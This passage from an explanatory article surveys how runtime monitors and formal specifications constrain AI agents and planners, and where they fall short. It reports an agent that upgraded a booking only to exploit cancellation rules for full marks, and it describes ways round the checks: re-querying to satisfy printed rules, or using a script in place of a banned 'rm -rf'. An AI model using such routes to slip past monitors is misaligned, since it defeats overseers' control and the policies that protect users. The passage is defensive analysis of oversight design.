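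All of this depends on 98 specifications that a language model drafted from the written policies. The researchers checked them clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark, but still found specifications to correct and others to add while auditing the results. Manual checking is hard to avoid at present. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models preserved the meaning of only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions when translating them into a formal planning language.

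### What the limit names and where the check sits

A limit restricts only the quantities in its encoding. If x is the average flow over an hour, x ≤ 40 allows the pump to run at its capacity of 100 for 24 minutes and then stop. A pipe that can't take more than 40 at any moment needs a limit on the momentary flow.

The airline rules have similar gaps. One specification requires the refund amount to depend on data from the reservation, but on its own it would allow a refund of twice the fare. In one case, an agent without a filter upgraded a passenger to business class because business bookings can be cancelled, and then cancelled the booking. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, although the benchmark gave it full marks. Their monitor would have blocked the cancellation because the agent had skipped the check for flown segments. But an agent that upgraded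 the booking, looked it up again and then made that check would satisfy both of their printed cancellation rules.

The monitor doesn't check a call that no specification mentions. Soteria has a strict mode, which blocks every call that the verified plan doesn't list. This stops actions nobody thought to forbid, but it also stops harmless ones, such as looking up a second reservation.

Blocking actions can't enforce a rule that requires the agent to act. Even if a filter stops the pump, it can't keep the tank from overflowing when the agent never orders the drain to open. One rule that requires an action, from He and colleagues, is that an agent must read a file back after writing it. Their verifier checks that every successful path in the plan includes this step, and the monitor checks for it again when the task ends.

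The check also has to come before the action. *Shielded FOND* (Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) compares an encoding that forbids any further action once a rule is broken with one that forbids the action that would break it. The paper proves both correct for planning, where the planner discards a bad plan before anyone carries it out, but only the second protects the site when the plan is controlling a running pump.

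Then the equipment has to carry out the action as the model describes it. The closed formula can return an action that the equipment can't perform. At a level of 78, the limit 78 + 5 + x ≤ 80 requires x ≤ −3, and the formula returns a flow of −3. The pump can't run backwards, so its controller sends 0, and the level reaches 83. A filter must therefore include the equipment's own limits and report when no allowed action exists.

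Timing causes similar errors. Schouwenaars and colleagues check the aircraft's position once a second, so at 4 metres a second it could cut across the corner of an obstacle between two checks. They enlarge every obstacle by about 2.8 metres to prevent this. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that must do two 20-minute jobs within a 50-minute process (taking the paper's time unit as a minute). A part must cool for 10 minutes between the jobs, or for 2 minutes with an explicit cooling action, but the planner's model omits this rule. A plan that starts the second job 1 minute after the first ends is valid in the model, but the machine can't carry it out. A plan that waits 11 minutes runs past the deadline. The method checks each proposed plan against every way the machine could behave and returns any conflict to the planner, which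 must then avoid it. In this example, a plan with the cooling action works.

Finally, a check covers only the commands that pass through it. A filter between the planner and the pump can't block commands from a manual switch or a second program with access to the pump. A terminal can give an agent many ways to do the same thing. He and colleagues ban the delete command "rm -rf", but that rule alone wouldn't stop a short script from deleting the same files.

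The pump's own controller is the best place for the last check because every command ends there. The controller can hold the momentary flow at or below 40, whoever sends the command. It can enforce the authorisation rule only if it also receives the authorisation status from a source the planner can't change.
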